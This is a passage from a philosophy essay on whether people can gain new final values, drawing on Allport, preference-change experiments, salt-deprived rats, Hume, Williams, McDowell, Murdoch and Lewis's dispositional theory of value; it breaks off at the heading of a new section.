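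Critics can reply that a familiar cue or a hidden reward sustains the habit. Some behaviourists suggested that an angler who has always fished on balmy June days may feel the urge to fish whenever his barometer at home in the city shows similar weather. Allport thought that such chance stimuli couldn't explain why people seek out occasions to pursue an interest and overcome obstacles to it. Hidden rewards are harder to dismiss. The old sailor may miss the fresh air and the company. Allport's craftsman, who cannot do a slipshod job even when high standards cost him money, may be working for the pride he feels.

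We could test the explanation of the sailor by offering him a substitute. If he misses only fresh air and company, a walking club should satisfy him. The craftsman's pride is different because he feels it only in work he considers good. A man who cared nothing about good workmanship would feel no pride in a well-made joint. The pride comes from the craftsman's caring about his work, so it can't explain the caring away.

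McDougall raised the further objection that if means become ends through practice, the skills people practise most, such as walking and dressing, should become their strongest passions. Allport conceded the point and amended his theory, so that a skill motivates a person only while it is still imperfect. A toddler walks for the sake of walking and a learner driver is eager to drive, but once they have mastered the skill, they mostly use it to get somewhere. Art, science and love continue to motivate people because nobody ever fully masters them.

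The amendment might explain why people tire of noughts and crosses sooner than of chess. It doesn't explain the miser very well, since he mastered saving long ago. We could say that no sum is ever enough for him, but if "unfinished" comes to mean whatever a person still cares about, the amendment no longer explains anything.

### Exposure, association and chilli

People can also come to like a thing they have never used as a means. In experiments published in 1968, the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of faces, some only once or twice and others up to 25 times. The more often people had seen an item, the more favourably they rated it. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect. Robert Bornstein pooled more than 200 experiments in 1989 and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, so exposure accounted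 for about 7 percent of the variation in liking. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Matthew Montoya and colleagues found that liking rises with repetition up to a point and then falls.

In evaluative conditioning, people come to like a neutral thing because it keeps appearing with something they already like. An experimenter might show them an unfamiliar logo several times beside a photograph of a smiling man. Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues combined more than 200 studies in 2010 and found an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations. The effect was larger among people who had noticed which things appeared together. A well-known experiment had seemed to produce such likings in people who hadn't noticed the pairings, and Tal Moran and colleagues repeated it in 2021 with 1,478 participants. They found a small effect when they used the original experiment's criterion to exclude participants who had noticed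 the pairings, and none when they used three other criteria.

A person who likes a logo for this reason needn't believe that the logo is useful for anything, so her liking isn't derived in the ordinary sense. But it may still depend on her attitude to the smiling man. It does if she likes the logo less after learning that he beats his dog, even though she has learned nothing new about the logo. Eva Walther and colleagues reported shifts of this kind in 2009. Rating a logo slightly higher is also much weaker than valuing it, since the participants would presumably not have minded if they had never seen it again.

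People who come to like chilli peppers undergo a much stronger change. Chilli burns because it contains capsaicin, which stimulates nerve endings that respond to heat and pain, and small children usually dislike it. Paul Rozin and Deborah Schiller (1980) studied how people in a Mexican village and students in the United States came to like it. Exposure alone did not seem to be enough, since the village's dogs and pigs had eaten scraps seasoned with chilli for years without coming to prefer them. People who liked chilli still felt the burn, and many enjoyed it. They were only slightly less sensitive to capsaicin than people who didn't like chilli.

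Rozin later explained this as "benign masochism". People can enjoy their body's reaction to a threat when they know they aren't in danger, as they do on a roller coaster, and many chilli lovers prefer a burn just short of what they can bear. Children in the village also saw older people enjoying chilli, which probably helped them come to like it.

Chilli is a better counterexample to fixed tastes than music is. A defender of fixed tastes can say that a practised listener hears more in an opera than a beginner does, but the chilli lover feels much the same burn that she once avoided. The defender might answer that she always liked harmless thrills and only had to learn that chilli is harmless. In that case, being told so should have been enough, but telling a four-year-old that the sauce won't harm her doesn't make her like it.

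### Rats that were short of salt

Lack of salt can reverse an animal's preference overnight. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught 12 rats to associate a metal lever with an extremely salty taste. Whenever the lever slid out of the wall, a tube delivered a 9 percent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall, but they approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

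One night Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then gripped, sniffed and nibbled it. Their interest in the sugar lever did not increase, and they still ignored the lever that signalled nothing. Over 80 percent also reacted to the salt lever with the tongue movements and paw licks that rats make when something tastes good.

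Yet the rats had always found such strong salt disgusting. Robinson and Berridge did not let them taste it again until later that day, when the rats reacted mostly with signs of pleasure. Five days after the test, when their sodium was back to normal, the lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the strong solution again in the meantime.

If a cue's value came only from past rewards, the rats should have avoided the lever until they had tasted the salt and found it good. Robinson and Berridge explain what happened with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). Without its term for events further in the future, the formula is

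value of the cue now = r + log κ

Here r is the value the rat has learned from experience and κ (the Greek letter kappa) stands for the effect of its present bodily state. In the state in which it learned about the lever, κ is 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the lever keeps its learned value. Suppose this value is −3. If a lack of sodium raises κ to 150, whose natural logarithm is about 5, the value of the lever becomes −3 + 5 = 2. (Multiplying r by κ would not work, because −3 times any positive number is still negative.)

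Only κ changes between the two days, because the rat's body has changed. The formula and r stay the same. So a fixed system can produce what looks like a complete reversal of values, much as a thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on in January and off in July.

*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) offers a model closer to the thermostat, a learning agent with a drive that tracks how far its body is from balance. Suppose the ideal sodium level stays at 100 and a mouthful of salt adds 10. At a level of 90, the mouthful removes a shortfall of 10, so we can score it as +10. At 100, it creates an excess of 10, so we score it as −10. Rats' brains respond similarly. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), a salty solution normally lowered the activity of rats' dopamine neurons, but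 after sodium depletion it raised their activity more than sugar had.

People's pleasures also vary with the state of their bodies. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* notes that food is more rewarding when we are hungry, and coolness when we are hot. We don't say that a person's values change whenever they get hungry.

The rats' attraction to the lever was not an ordinary derived preference, since nibbling metal doesn't supply salt. It also doesn't seem to have come from working out how to get salt, because rats in some earlier experiments didn't pursue actions that would have got them salt until they had tasted it while short of sodium. Robinson and Berridge think that a distinctive cue made the difference in their own experiment. The attraction faded once the rats' sodium returned to normal, so it was too short-lived to be a new final value. Robinson and Berridge suggest that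 addicts could likewise want a drug that they know they will find unpleasant, which would be another case of wanting without valuing.

### Preferring what one has chosen

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate several items, choose between two of them, and then rate them all again. Their ratings of the chosen item tended to rise, and their ratings of the rejected one tended to fall. Psychologists add the rise and the fall together and call the total the spread. The usual explanation, from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, is that people find it uncomfortable to have turned down something good, so they come to think less of it. Researchers repeated Brehm's experiment many times over the next fifty years and kept finding a spread.

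Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), argued that people whose preferences never change would also produce a spread, because a choice reveals preferences that a rough rating has missed. One of their examples is an experiment in which young children chose between items they had rated equally. Each child chose between two items, then between the rejected item and a third. Only 37 percent chose the previously rejected item, and the experimenters concluded that rejecting it had made the children like it less.

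But suppose each child had a fixed order of preference that the ratings were too coarse to pick up. Three of the six possible orders (ABC, ACB and CAB) put A above B, and two of those three also put C above B. So even if the children's preferences had not changed, only about a third of them should have chosen B, which is close to what happened.

Chen and Risen's proof extends this reasoning to ratings. They assume that ratings are accurate on average but not perfect, and that people tend to choose what they prefer. Suppose everyone in a group first rates item i higher than item j by d points. Chen and Risen say that if nobody's preferences change, the average gap in the second ratings will be d again. But the people who choose i probably have a stronger preference for i over j than the people who choose j. So the average gap should be more than d among those who choose i, and less than d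 among those who choose j. In both groups, the chosen item's average rating rises relative to the rejected item's, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that the theorem is false as stated by describing a model that satisfies all of Chen and Risen's assumptions but in which the spread can be negative. The mistake is to assume that the average gap will be d again. Suppose a woman prefers a holiday in Greece to one in Turkey by 1 point, but happens to rate Greece 2 points higher the first time. She will probably choose Greece. On average, her second ratings will be only 1 point apart, so her preference for Greece will seem to have weakened.

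The theorem does hold when the first ratings are equal. Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that Brehm's design is flawed because it can produce a spread even when preferences are fixed, but they think decades of consistently positive results are still informative. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, showed how misleading the design can be by simulating people with fixed preferences and noisy ratings. The simulated people showed a clear spread after difficult choices and hardly any after easy ones, as dissonance theory predicts for real people.

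Researchers have since tried several ways around the flaw. Chen and Risen asked some students to rank art prints twice before choosing between two of them. The rankings of those two prints still spread apart, although the choice came too late to have caused it. In Chen and Risen's first study, students who chose after the first ranking but before the second showed no reliable extra spread. In a second study with more meaningful choices, the extra spread fell just short of statistical significance. Tali Sharot and colleagues told people that they were choosing between two holiday destinations shown too briefly to see, when the screen had really shown strings of nonsense letters. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen, but their ratings did not change when a computer had made the choice.

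Izuma and Murayama pooled four studies that had dealt with the flaw and found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 such studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40, with no evidence that publication bias explained it. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports an experiment that found no effect, but on the whole, choosing probably changes people's preferences a little.

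It is less clear how long the change lasts. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes an early experiment in which people chose between jobs. Their ratings had shifted in favour of the chosen job after fifteen minutes, but the shift was gone after ninety. The kind of change is also unclear. According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people learn what they like partly by watching what they choose. A student who picks a Monet over a Chagall may conclude that she likes Monet more than she thought, which would change her beliefs about herself. Even if the choice directly changes how much she likes the two painters, it mostly reorders things she already liked.

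### Sour grapes

People often have few options, and this can affect what they want. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster discussed people who stop wanting what they cannot get. He took his title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox changes his beliefs about the grapes, but Elster was more interested in people who see the unavailable thing accurately and stop wanting it. He called the results adaptive preferences.

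Elster contrasted sour grapes with deliberately adjusting one's wants, as the Stoics advised. Someone who can no longer climb mountains may decide to take up painting them and train herself to love it. With sour grapes, the change happens without the person noticing, because it relieves a frustration. Elster also thought that sour grapes usually makes people think less of what they can't have, whereas someone who plans the change can aim to get more out of what she does have.

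He also distinguished adaptive preferences from preferences that people learn from experience. A woman who prefers the country after living in both the city and the country will probably still prefer it when a friend offers her a flat in town. But a villager who looked down on city life only because he couldn't afford it may decide to move there once he has the money.

Economists such as von Weizsäcker also call preferences adaptive when people grow attached to what they are used to. Suppose a tea drinker would switch to coffee only if someone paid him 5 euros a week. Once he is used to coffee, he would go back to tea only for the same payment. If he always preferred what he didn't have, he might pay 5 euros to switch to coffee and another 5 to switch back, which would leave him drinking tea again with 10 euros less.

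Under certain assumptions, von Weizsäcker proves that people with adaptive preferences never return to the bundle of goods they started with through a series of changes that each seem an improvement at the time. He also proves that, when there are no such cycles, a fixed function ranks bundles by whether a series of improvements can lead from one to another. But this function doesn't represent a person's current preferences, which depend on what that person is used to.

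Sour grapes doesn't support step 1 of the argument, which requires people to gain a value rather than lose one. But people also grow fond of what they are stuck with. Allport mentions a professional hostess who once found her role irksome, but grew fond of it and was unhappy when she lost it. Her fondness outlasted the circumstances that produced it, which suggests that she had come to value the role itself.

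### Which changes count against fixed starting values

The starting-values reading holds that agents act only on the values they began with. The salt experiment is not evidence against it, because the rats' fixed responses to their bodily state can explain their behaviour. A permanent change in the body, however, can come with a new value. A child who grows up to care about romance has gained one, whatever part hormones played.

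Sour grapes counts as a change in values only when the new attitude survives a change in what is available. A villager who wants city life as soon as he can afford it may have valued it all along and put it out of his mind, but if he comes to love his village so much that he stays when he could leave, he has gained a value. The experiments on choice don't refute the starting-values reading, since they mostly show small shifts among things people already liked. Laboratory studies of exposure and association show that people can come to like things without any reason to, but these likings are too slight to count as valuing. A taste for chilli can count if it goes beyond enjoying the burn. Someone who grows her own peppers and is upset when frost kills them has come to value something she would have spat out as a child.

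The sailor and the craftsman are the clearest counterexamples because they have lasting feelings about something they once wanted only for the wages, and they treat it as a source of reasons after the wages stop mattering. Allport's evidence for such people is mostly anecdotal, so it doesn't show how common they are, but one real case is enough to refute the starting-values reading.

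## Whether reasoning or closer attention can produce a new value

Allport's sailor went to sea for the wages and grew to love it without arguing himself into it. But people also change after thinking something over, or after looking again at something they had dismissed, and they often say they came to see that it was worth caring about. If they are right, thought might lead someone to value a thing that nothing in her present motives supports. Humean philosophers deny that reasoning can do this. In the notation used earlier, they restrict the revision rule R so that whenever an agent reasons her way from V(t) to V(t + 1), she must reason at least partly from something in V(t).

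### Hume on reason and desire

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason alone can never produce an action or oppose a passion, a term he used for desires as well as emotions. He divided reasoning into two kinds, one about abstract relations, as in arithmetic, and one about causes and effects. Arithmetic alone doesn't move anyone to act. A merchant adds up his account with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt. Reasoning about causes shows us how to get what we want or avoid what we dread, but if we cared about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that one leads to the other would not move us.

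Hume inferred that reason can't hold back a passion either, since only a contrary impulse could do that, and reason produces no impulses. He thought that when people feel torn between reason and desire, they are really torn between two desires, one of which is calm. Benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children can move us so calmly that we mistake them for reason. So if someone says she came to a new value through cool reflection, a Humean can answer that it came from a calm desire.

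Hume allowed only two ways for a passion to be unreasonable. It can rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or it can lead us to choose means that won't work. Even then, he said, the fault is strictly in the judgment. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it once someone convinces him that it isn't. He still wants delicious things as much as ever, so his case is like the penicillin one. Hume thought that a preference without such a mistake is never contrary to reason, even if a man would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched.

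One of Hume's arguments is that a passion doesn't represent anything, so it can't be false or conflict with reason. He wrote that his being angry no more referred to anything else than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall did. This is hard to believe, since people are usually angry at someone for something they think that person did. But a Humean doesn't need this argument and can treat the claim about reason as a hypothesis about how human minds work.

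### Roberta and the textile workers

Sinhababu takes this approach, claiming only that human beings fit the theory, not that every possible agent must. He argues that reasoning can produce a desire only if a desire went into it, a principle he calls "Desire Out? Desire In!"

Stephen Darwall offered an apparent counterexample. Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town. She knows vaguely that poverty exists but sees no connection to her own life. At university she watches a film about textile workers in the southern United States, who get brown lung, earn little and work for employers who break the law to keep unions out. The film shocks and dismays her. In the discussion afterwards someone proposes a boycott, and she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets. Darwall holds that her awareness of the workers' suffering moved her, and that she had no earlier desire that would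 explain this.

Sinhababu answers that Roberta's dismay is evidence of an earlier desire. People feel displeasure when they vividly picture the opposite of what they want, or learn that they are less likely to get it. Darwall thinks it implausible that Roberta saw the film as an opportunity to satisfy a desire to relieve suffering. Sinhababu agrees that she didn't see it as an opportunity, but he thinks she wanted people not to suffer and would be pleased if somebody else helped the workers. Darwall also asks why she had never looked for ways to satisfy this desire. Sinhababu compares it with his own strong desire that his mother not come to harm, which he doesn't think about most days because he believes she is safe.

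A review of Sinhababu's later book, *Humean Nature*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this convincing and adds the case of Carrie, who has never worried about money. Then a vivid account of what happens to people who don't save for retirement fills her with anxiety, and she starts to save. She probably wanted to be comfortable in old age all along, since otherwise the account would not have worried her.

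Sinhababu also imagines Pinkerton, a somewhat sadistic man who dislikes working-class people. He watches the same film, pictures the workers' lives just as vividly, and asks about a summer job helping the management break the union. So imagination alone can't explain why Roberta handed out leaflets. Sinhababu acknowledges that an opponent could accept this and say that Roberta and Pinkerton differ in some mental state other than desire.

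Roberta's dismay shows that she was already prone to be upset by the sight of suffering. It does not show whether she already had a desire that people not suffer or only a disposition to acquire one, since either would have produced the same dismay. If she had the desire, her concern was already in V(t). If she had only the disposition, it belonged to R, and the film gave her a new desire. Her childhood could help us decide. A girl who wanted others not to suffer would probably have minded when a classmate broke an arm. If nothing of that kind had ever bothered her, she more plausibly gained the desire at the film.

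Sinhababu argues from simplicity. Everyone accepts that hunger, thirst and lust are desires that reasoning didn't create, so a theory that explains Roberta's conduct by another such desire needs fewer kinds of motive. He uses the same argument against the idea that a belief about duty can move someone by itself. Suppose a teacher has promised to return essays tomorrow, and friends invite her to a party. She stays in to mark the essays and says she is doing what she has to do, not what she wants to do. On his account, she has an aversion to breaking her promise, and her duty doesn't feel like wanting because aversions make us anxious or relieved, while positive desires make us disappointed or delighted. A man surrounded by bees feels the same anxiety without any thought of duty, so Sinhababu's opponents have to accept that aversions exist too.

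May (2013) argues in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do* that the Humean theory rules out some of our ordinary explanations of actions, so the burden of proof falls on Humeans. Simplicity is a good reason to choose between theories only if they explain the facts equally well. An aversion to breaking promises explains the teacher's case well if breaking them has always bothered her. The explanation is less obvious for a woman who feels her first qualm about leather shoes after reading an argument about animals. A Humean would say that she has long been averse to doing wrong and has now learned that buying leather is wrong. If so, her new attitude to leather derives from that older aversion.

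According to the review of his book, Sinhababu holds that intrinsic desires never change through reasoning. If he is right, reasoning can give us new derived values but no new final ones. People could still gain new final values in other ways, as the sailor did.

### Owen Wingrave and the limits of deliberation

In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could arrive at it by deliberating soundly from motives she already has. He called such reasons internal. An external reason would be one she had whatever her motives were, and he doubted that there are any.

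His example comes from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's male ancestors were all soldiers, and his family insists that he join the army because family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. His family might still say that there is a reason for him to enlist.

Williams starts from the idea that a reason must be something a person could act on, so it must be able to explain an action. An external reason could not by itself explain why Owen enlisted, since it would have applied equally while he was refusing to. His coming to believe that his family's tradition was a reason might explain it. But a man who believes that already has a motive to enlist, so he now has an internal reason. The difficulty is how Owen could come to believe it. Stirring speeches from his relatives might persuade him, but someone who believes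 in external reasons wants him to acquire the motive because he is considering the matter correctly. Williams takes this to mean that Owen would acquire it if he deliberated rationally, whatever he wanted at the start. But Owen would have to deliberate from some motive, and he has none that would lead him to enlist.

One reply is that a rational person always wants to do whatever he has reason to do, so Owen only needs to believe that there is a reason. Williams answers that this postpones the problem, because we still don't know what Owen would be believing.

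Williams counts many things as a person's motives, including loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and habits of judging things good or bad, and none of them needs to be selfish. He also excludes some apparent reasons. For example, a man who wants a gin and tonic but doesn't know that the bottle in front of him contains petrol has no reason to drink from it.

Williams also counts many kinds of thinking as deliberation. A person deliberates when she looks for the cheapest or most pleasant way to get something, arranges to do two things at different times because she can't do them together, decides which of two conflicting aims matters more to her, or works out what would make an evening entertaining. By imagining more concretely what something would be like, she may also lose her desire for it or form a new one. So her motives are not, in his words, "statically given". Here he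 allows more than Sinhababu does, because a desire that comes from imagining something needn't be a desire for a means to something she already wanted.

Suppose Owen loves the people of his village, and a hostile army is approaching. He has never thought of soldiers as protecting anyone, but when he imagines the occupation in detail, he may come to want to enlist. If so, he already had an internal reason to enlist, although he had no desire to be a soldier the week before. A year in the army may change what he cares about again, and he will then deliberate from those new motives. His present motives limit what he has reason to do now, but after many such steps he may have reasons that he couldn't have reached in one. Family pride still gives him no reason to enlist if nothing he cares about leads to it.

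How firm this limit is depends on what counts as deliberation. Williams says there is no fixed boundary between rational thought, inspiration and conversion, and he considers it a merit of his theory that it preserves this vagueness. But if we count every change that follows a vivid experience as deliberation, we can hardly ever say that someone lacked a reason. Williams could answer that a vague limit may still exclude clear cases, just as "bald" is a vague word but some men are plainly not bald.

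The limit applies to reasons and not to values. If his relatives' speeches worked, Owen would come to value family honour, though on Williams's view he had no reason to beforehand. Williams also allows us to call a person selfish or cruel for not caring about something, but he thinks it is a bluff to call him irrational when nothing he cares about supports it. (The philosopher Agnes Callard argues that internal reasons don't account for people who are trying to acquire a value.)

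### Seeing a reason after a conversion

John McDowell, in *Might there be external reasons?* (1995), agreed that deliberation from Owen's present motives need not lead him to an external reason, but denied that someone who believes in external reasons has to supply a deliberation that would. A person might come to see a reason because of a good upbringing or through something like a conversion. Cadilha (2019), in *An Unrealistic Account of Moral Reasons*, quotes his description of this as a transition "to deliberating correctly, not one effected by deliberating correctly". McDowell asks why we shouldn't say that a person who ends up considering the matter correctly has become aware of a reason she had all along.

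Cadilha illustrates the view with a wallet that a passer-by has dropped. Someone with a decent upbringing sees a reason to give it back. Someone without that upbringing may not, and perhaps no argument based on what he already cares about would convince him. According to McDowell, both of them have a reason to return the wallet. Axel Honneth objected that this gives argument too small a role, since a person who grew up badly could not reason his way to a moral sensibility, just as someone closed to modern music could not reason his way to enjoying twelve-tone music.

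Moezzi quotes Williams's reply in *Normativity in Internal Reason and External Reason Debate*. Williams pointed out that his account already gives imagination a part in deliberation, so it may cover some conversions. He also complained that McDowell's account doesn't identify anything distinctive about the person. The claim that someone who deliberated correctly would give back the wallet is a general norm, whereas a claim about this man's reasons should be specifically about him. This objection concerns how we use the phrase "his reason" and doesn't show that the norm is false. Brunero examines several newer arguments for Williams's side in *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons* and concludes that none gives sufficient reason to accept it.

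For McDowell, a conversion seems to change both what a person believes and what she values. He holds that someone who sees no reason to act well lacks a certain way of seeing situations, not an additional desire. Cadilha objects that, on this view, two people who understand a situation in exactly the same way could never see different reasons to act. Pinkerton seems to be a counterexample. He knows every fact in the film that Roberta knows, so McDowell would have to say that Pinkerton has missed something about the workers. But if he has missed only that their suffering matters, his mistake seems hard to distinguish from not caring about them.

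It is also difficult to tell whether someone has come to see a real value or has been indoctrinated. *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion* describes conversion, broadly, as a change in someone's way of thinking, and asks what could justify it. Suppose Owen spends a month with a regiment and comes home devoted to his family's honour. His family says that he finally sees why it matters, and his friends say that the regiment has indoctrinated him. They agree about how V(t) has changed. McDowell says that we have only "our own lights" to go by, and that looking for a check from outside our whole outlook is a fantasy. Cadilha objects that whether someone sees moral reasons then depends on luck in upbringing. Luck isn't a decisive objection by itself, since learning to read also depends partly on luck. But people who can read can prove it to those who can't, for example by repeating a message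 that a stranger has written down, whereas Owen's family has no similar way to prove to his friends that he now sees a real value.

### Murdoch's mother-in-law

The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch gave an example of a quieter change in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970). A woman she calls M thinks her son has married beneath him. M finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, too familiar, sometimes rude and always tiresomely juvenile. M behaves perfectly towards D throughout. To make sure the change is all in M's mind, Murdoch supposes that D has emigrated or died. M tells herself she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and decides to look again. In time she comes to see D as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and delightfully youthful rather than childish.

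Murdoch used the example against philosophers who located morality in choices and outward conduct. M's conduct doesn't change, but she seems to have done something morally important. The New Republic's *Iris Murdoch* describes a similar idea in Aristotle, that goodness consists in a lifelong effort to cultivate patterns of motivation, attention and reaction rather than in isolated moments of willing. It credits Murdoch's influence with eventually leading Oxford philosophers to bring this idea into their own work.

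M may only have changed her beliefs. Perhaps she took D's familiarity for disrespect and now thinks D was trying to be friendly. M has always liked friendliness, so she didn't need a new value to warm to D. Or she may have had the facts right all along and come to care about different ones. She knew that D was spontaneous, but it didn't count in D's favour, much as the man in Dietrich and List's example knew that cream was unhealthy before he had gallstones. In that case her values changed, though perhaps only in the weight she gave spontaneity.

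We could try to separate these possibilities by introducing M to another young woman with D's manners, whose intentions M has no reason to misjudge. If M now likes such manners wherever she meets them, and once disliked them even in people she knew meant well, her values have probably changed. If she still finds them tiresome in the other woman, she has either learned something about D or become fond of her in particular. If M cared what happened to D for D's own sake, that fondness would be a new final value even if M's taste in manners stayed the same.

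Some of M's words make it hard to separate belief from value. "Vulgar" both describes and condemns D's behaviour, while "refreshingly simple" describes and praises perhaps the same behaviour. McDowell would say that M comes to see D more accurately and values her for what she sees, and that we needn't separate this into a neutral belief and a liking. But we can ask M what D did at dinner. If her account is the same before and after her view of D changes, it seems fair to say that what changed is how she responds to what D did.

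A Humean can point out that M had a motive for looking again, since she wanted to be fair and was ashamed of her jealousy. That motive explains why she paid attention but not everything that followed. To be fair to D, M needed only an accurate opinion of her, which she could have formed without growing fond of her. So if she did become fond of D, the fondness was not a means to being fair. Looking again may have produced it without any inference from premises, as caring for a baby produced love in the mother in Allport's example. Sinhababu's principle would allow that.

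Murdoch admitted that some people would say M was deceiving herself. A mother who has to live with her son's choice has a reason to think well of his wife, and people can grow fond of what they are stuck with, the reverse of sour grapes. Murdoch supposes that D, the wife, is gone, which makes self-deception less likely but doesn't rule it out, since M may still want to think that her son chose well. M is also an invented character, so although her story makes it plausible that attention can change values, a reader who doubts that it ever does could tell the story differently.

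### What people would value if they were fully acquainted with it

M seems to have got closer to the truth about D. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), offered a way to make sense of this without supposing that value exists independently of people. His theory can be put in two steps:

1. To value something is to desire to desire it.
2. Something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under conditions of the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it.

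A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes doesn't value them by this definition either. The definition is weaker than the one used so far, but the theory would work in much the same way with either. Imaginative acquaintance is more than knowing facts. Someone can know how many people die in famines without having imagined what it is like to watch a child starve.

On this theory, a person's values can change while the standard stays fixed. If people would value poetry after imagining a life with it as fully as possible, then poetry was already a value when Mill was theoretically indifferent to it, and he began to find this out in 1828. The standard is a fact about which values R would produce after a certain kind of experience. It is not in V(0), because Mill didn't yet value poetry.

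The theory also makes values depend on what people happen to be like. If all of us were disposed to value seasickness once we had imagined it fully, seasickness would be a value. If people's dispositions differ, something may be a value for one group but not for another, depending on whom "we" refers to.

Other philosophers have proposed similar theories of what is good for a single person, known as full-information theories. Richard Brandt (1979) asked which desires would survive if a person repeatedly and vividly reminded herself of all the relevant facts. Peter Railton (1986) asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. As in Hume's example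 of the fruit, Lonnie gains no new value, because he has wanted to feel better from the start. The theories are more ambitious when applied to whether a person should want the life of a monk or that of an explorer, since the experiences that inform her may also shape what she wants.

### Experience that changes the judge

David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) raised this difficulty. It seems that a person must experience a life to know fully what it is like. Sobel pointed out that the character of some lives depends partly on what the people living them don't know. Someone who has lived in a modern city can't then find out what Amish life is like for a person who has known nothing else. If the judge tries out lives one after another, she brings her memories of earlier lives into the later ones. Sobel also considered making her forget each life before she starts the next, and restoring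 all her memories at the end. But then she would suddenly remember hundreds of lives with different loves and convictions, and there is little reason to trust her judgment of them.

Rosati added that the judge could appreciate each life only if she had the traits that make it appealing. A naturally restless person can't experience a monastery as a contented monk does unless she becomes less restless. By the time the judge can assess all the lives open to her, she may be so different from the person she is judging for that it isn't clear why her preferences should settle what is good for that person.

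A simple calculation shows how the verdict can depend on the order of the experiences. Suppose a woman starts by valuing a quiet life and an adventurous life at 5 each. Every year she spends in one of them moves the value she puts on it halfway towards 10 and the value she puts on the other halfway towards 0:

| Order | After the first year | After the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet, then adventurous | quiet 7.5, adventurous 2.5 | quiet 3.75, adventurous 6.25 |
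| Adventurous, then quiet | quiet 2.5, adventurous 7.5 | quiet 6.25, adventurous 3.75 |

Both orders give her a year of each life, but she ends up preferring whichever she lived last. Even if she keeps alternating, each life's value eventually swings between about 6.7 and 3.3, and the life she has just lived always has the higher value. So the question of which life she would prefer if she knew both has no single answer.

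A defender of Lewis could reply that he asked for imaginative acquaintance, and that a person can imagine life in a monastery without becoming a monk. This probably reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The more vividly someone imagines a life, the more the imagining may change her, as novels sometimes do, but if she imagines it only faintly, she may get it wrong.

One could instead prescribe an order, or say which changes count as learning and which as damage. A year of solitary confinement teaches a person what solitary confinement is like, but we wouldn't trust her judgment if it left her terrified of company. But we need some view of good judgment to make this distinction, and the theory was supposed to explain what is good by reference to the judge. Railton's version helps a little, because the informed person doesn't have to want for the actual person what she now wants for herself.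 An explorer could advise her shy younger self to stay at home. A monk might give the same girl different advice, though, and both could be informed versions of her.

A more modest reply is to accept only the rankings a person would give whatever the order of her experiences. If the woman would rank a life of constant pain below both the quiet life and the adventurous one, whichever she had tried last, then by this standard it is worse for her. The standard does not determine which of the other two is better. This seems the best reply, because it keeps the standard for many important cases and gives it up where the ranking depends on the order of experience. But the standard may then fail to rank the options people find hardest to choose between.

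### Discovery and mere change

Suppose the woman has lived the adventurous life last and says she has discovered that adventure is better. On the modest version of the theory, she is mistaken, because she has come to prefer adventure and would have said the same of quiet if she had tried the two lives in the other order. But she would be right to say she has discovered that constant pain is bad for her. This distinction is similar to Ammann's test, under which a change of values is real only if it could have taken another path. By that test, a value that people would reach by every path was latent in them, and Lewis could describe reaching it as a discovery.

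A realist about value holds that some things are worth valuing whether or not anyone would come to value them. For her, the order of a person's experiences doesn't decide whether a change is a discovery. If quiet really is better, then the woman who tried it last has got something right, though perhaps by luck. Sobel's and Rosati's objection doesn't change the realist's standard, but it makes it harder for her to explain how anyone knows what the standard is, since two equally experienced people can disagree and each will feel that experience has taught her something. The same problem arose with Owen's family and his friends.

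An anti-realist who thinks there are no facts about what is worth valuing can't describe a new value as a discovery in this sense. She can still say, with Hume, that some changes correct a false belief. She can also call her own change an improvement, judging by the values she has now. But that judgment is weak evidence that the change was good, because people nearly always approve of their present values when they judge by those same values. Owen will approve of his values whether the regiment converts him or he goes on refusing to enlist. His approval of a conversion would be more informative if he could also explain the change in terms that his earlier self would have accepted.

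A person's values can change through a discovery. If Mill discovered that poetry was worth caring about for its own sake and then came to care about it, he gained a final value through the discovery. The worth of poetry stayed the same, if the realist is right, or a human disposition to value it did, if Lewis is. Mill valued neither of these at the start, so a fixed standard of this kind does not support the claim that he acted only on his starting values.

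## Setting out to acquire a value one does not yet have

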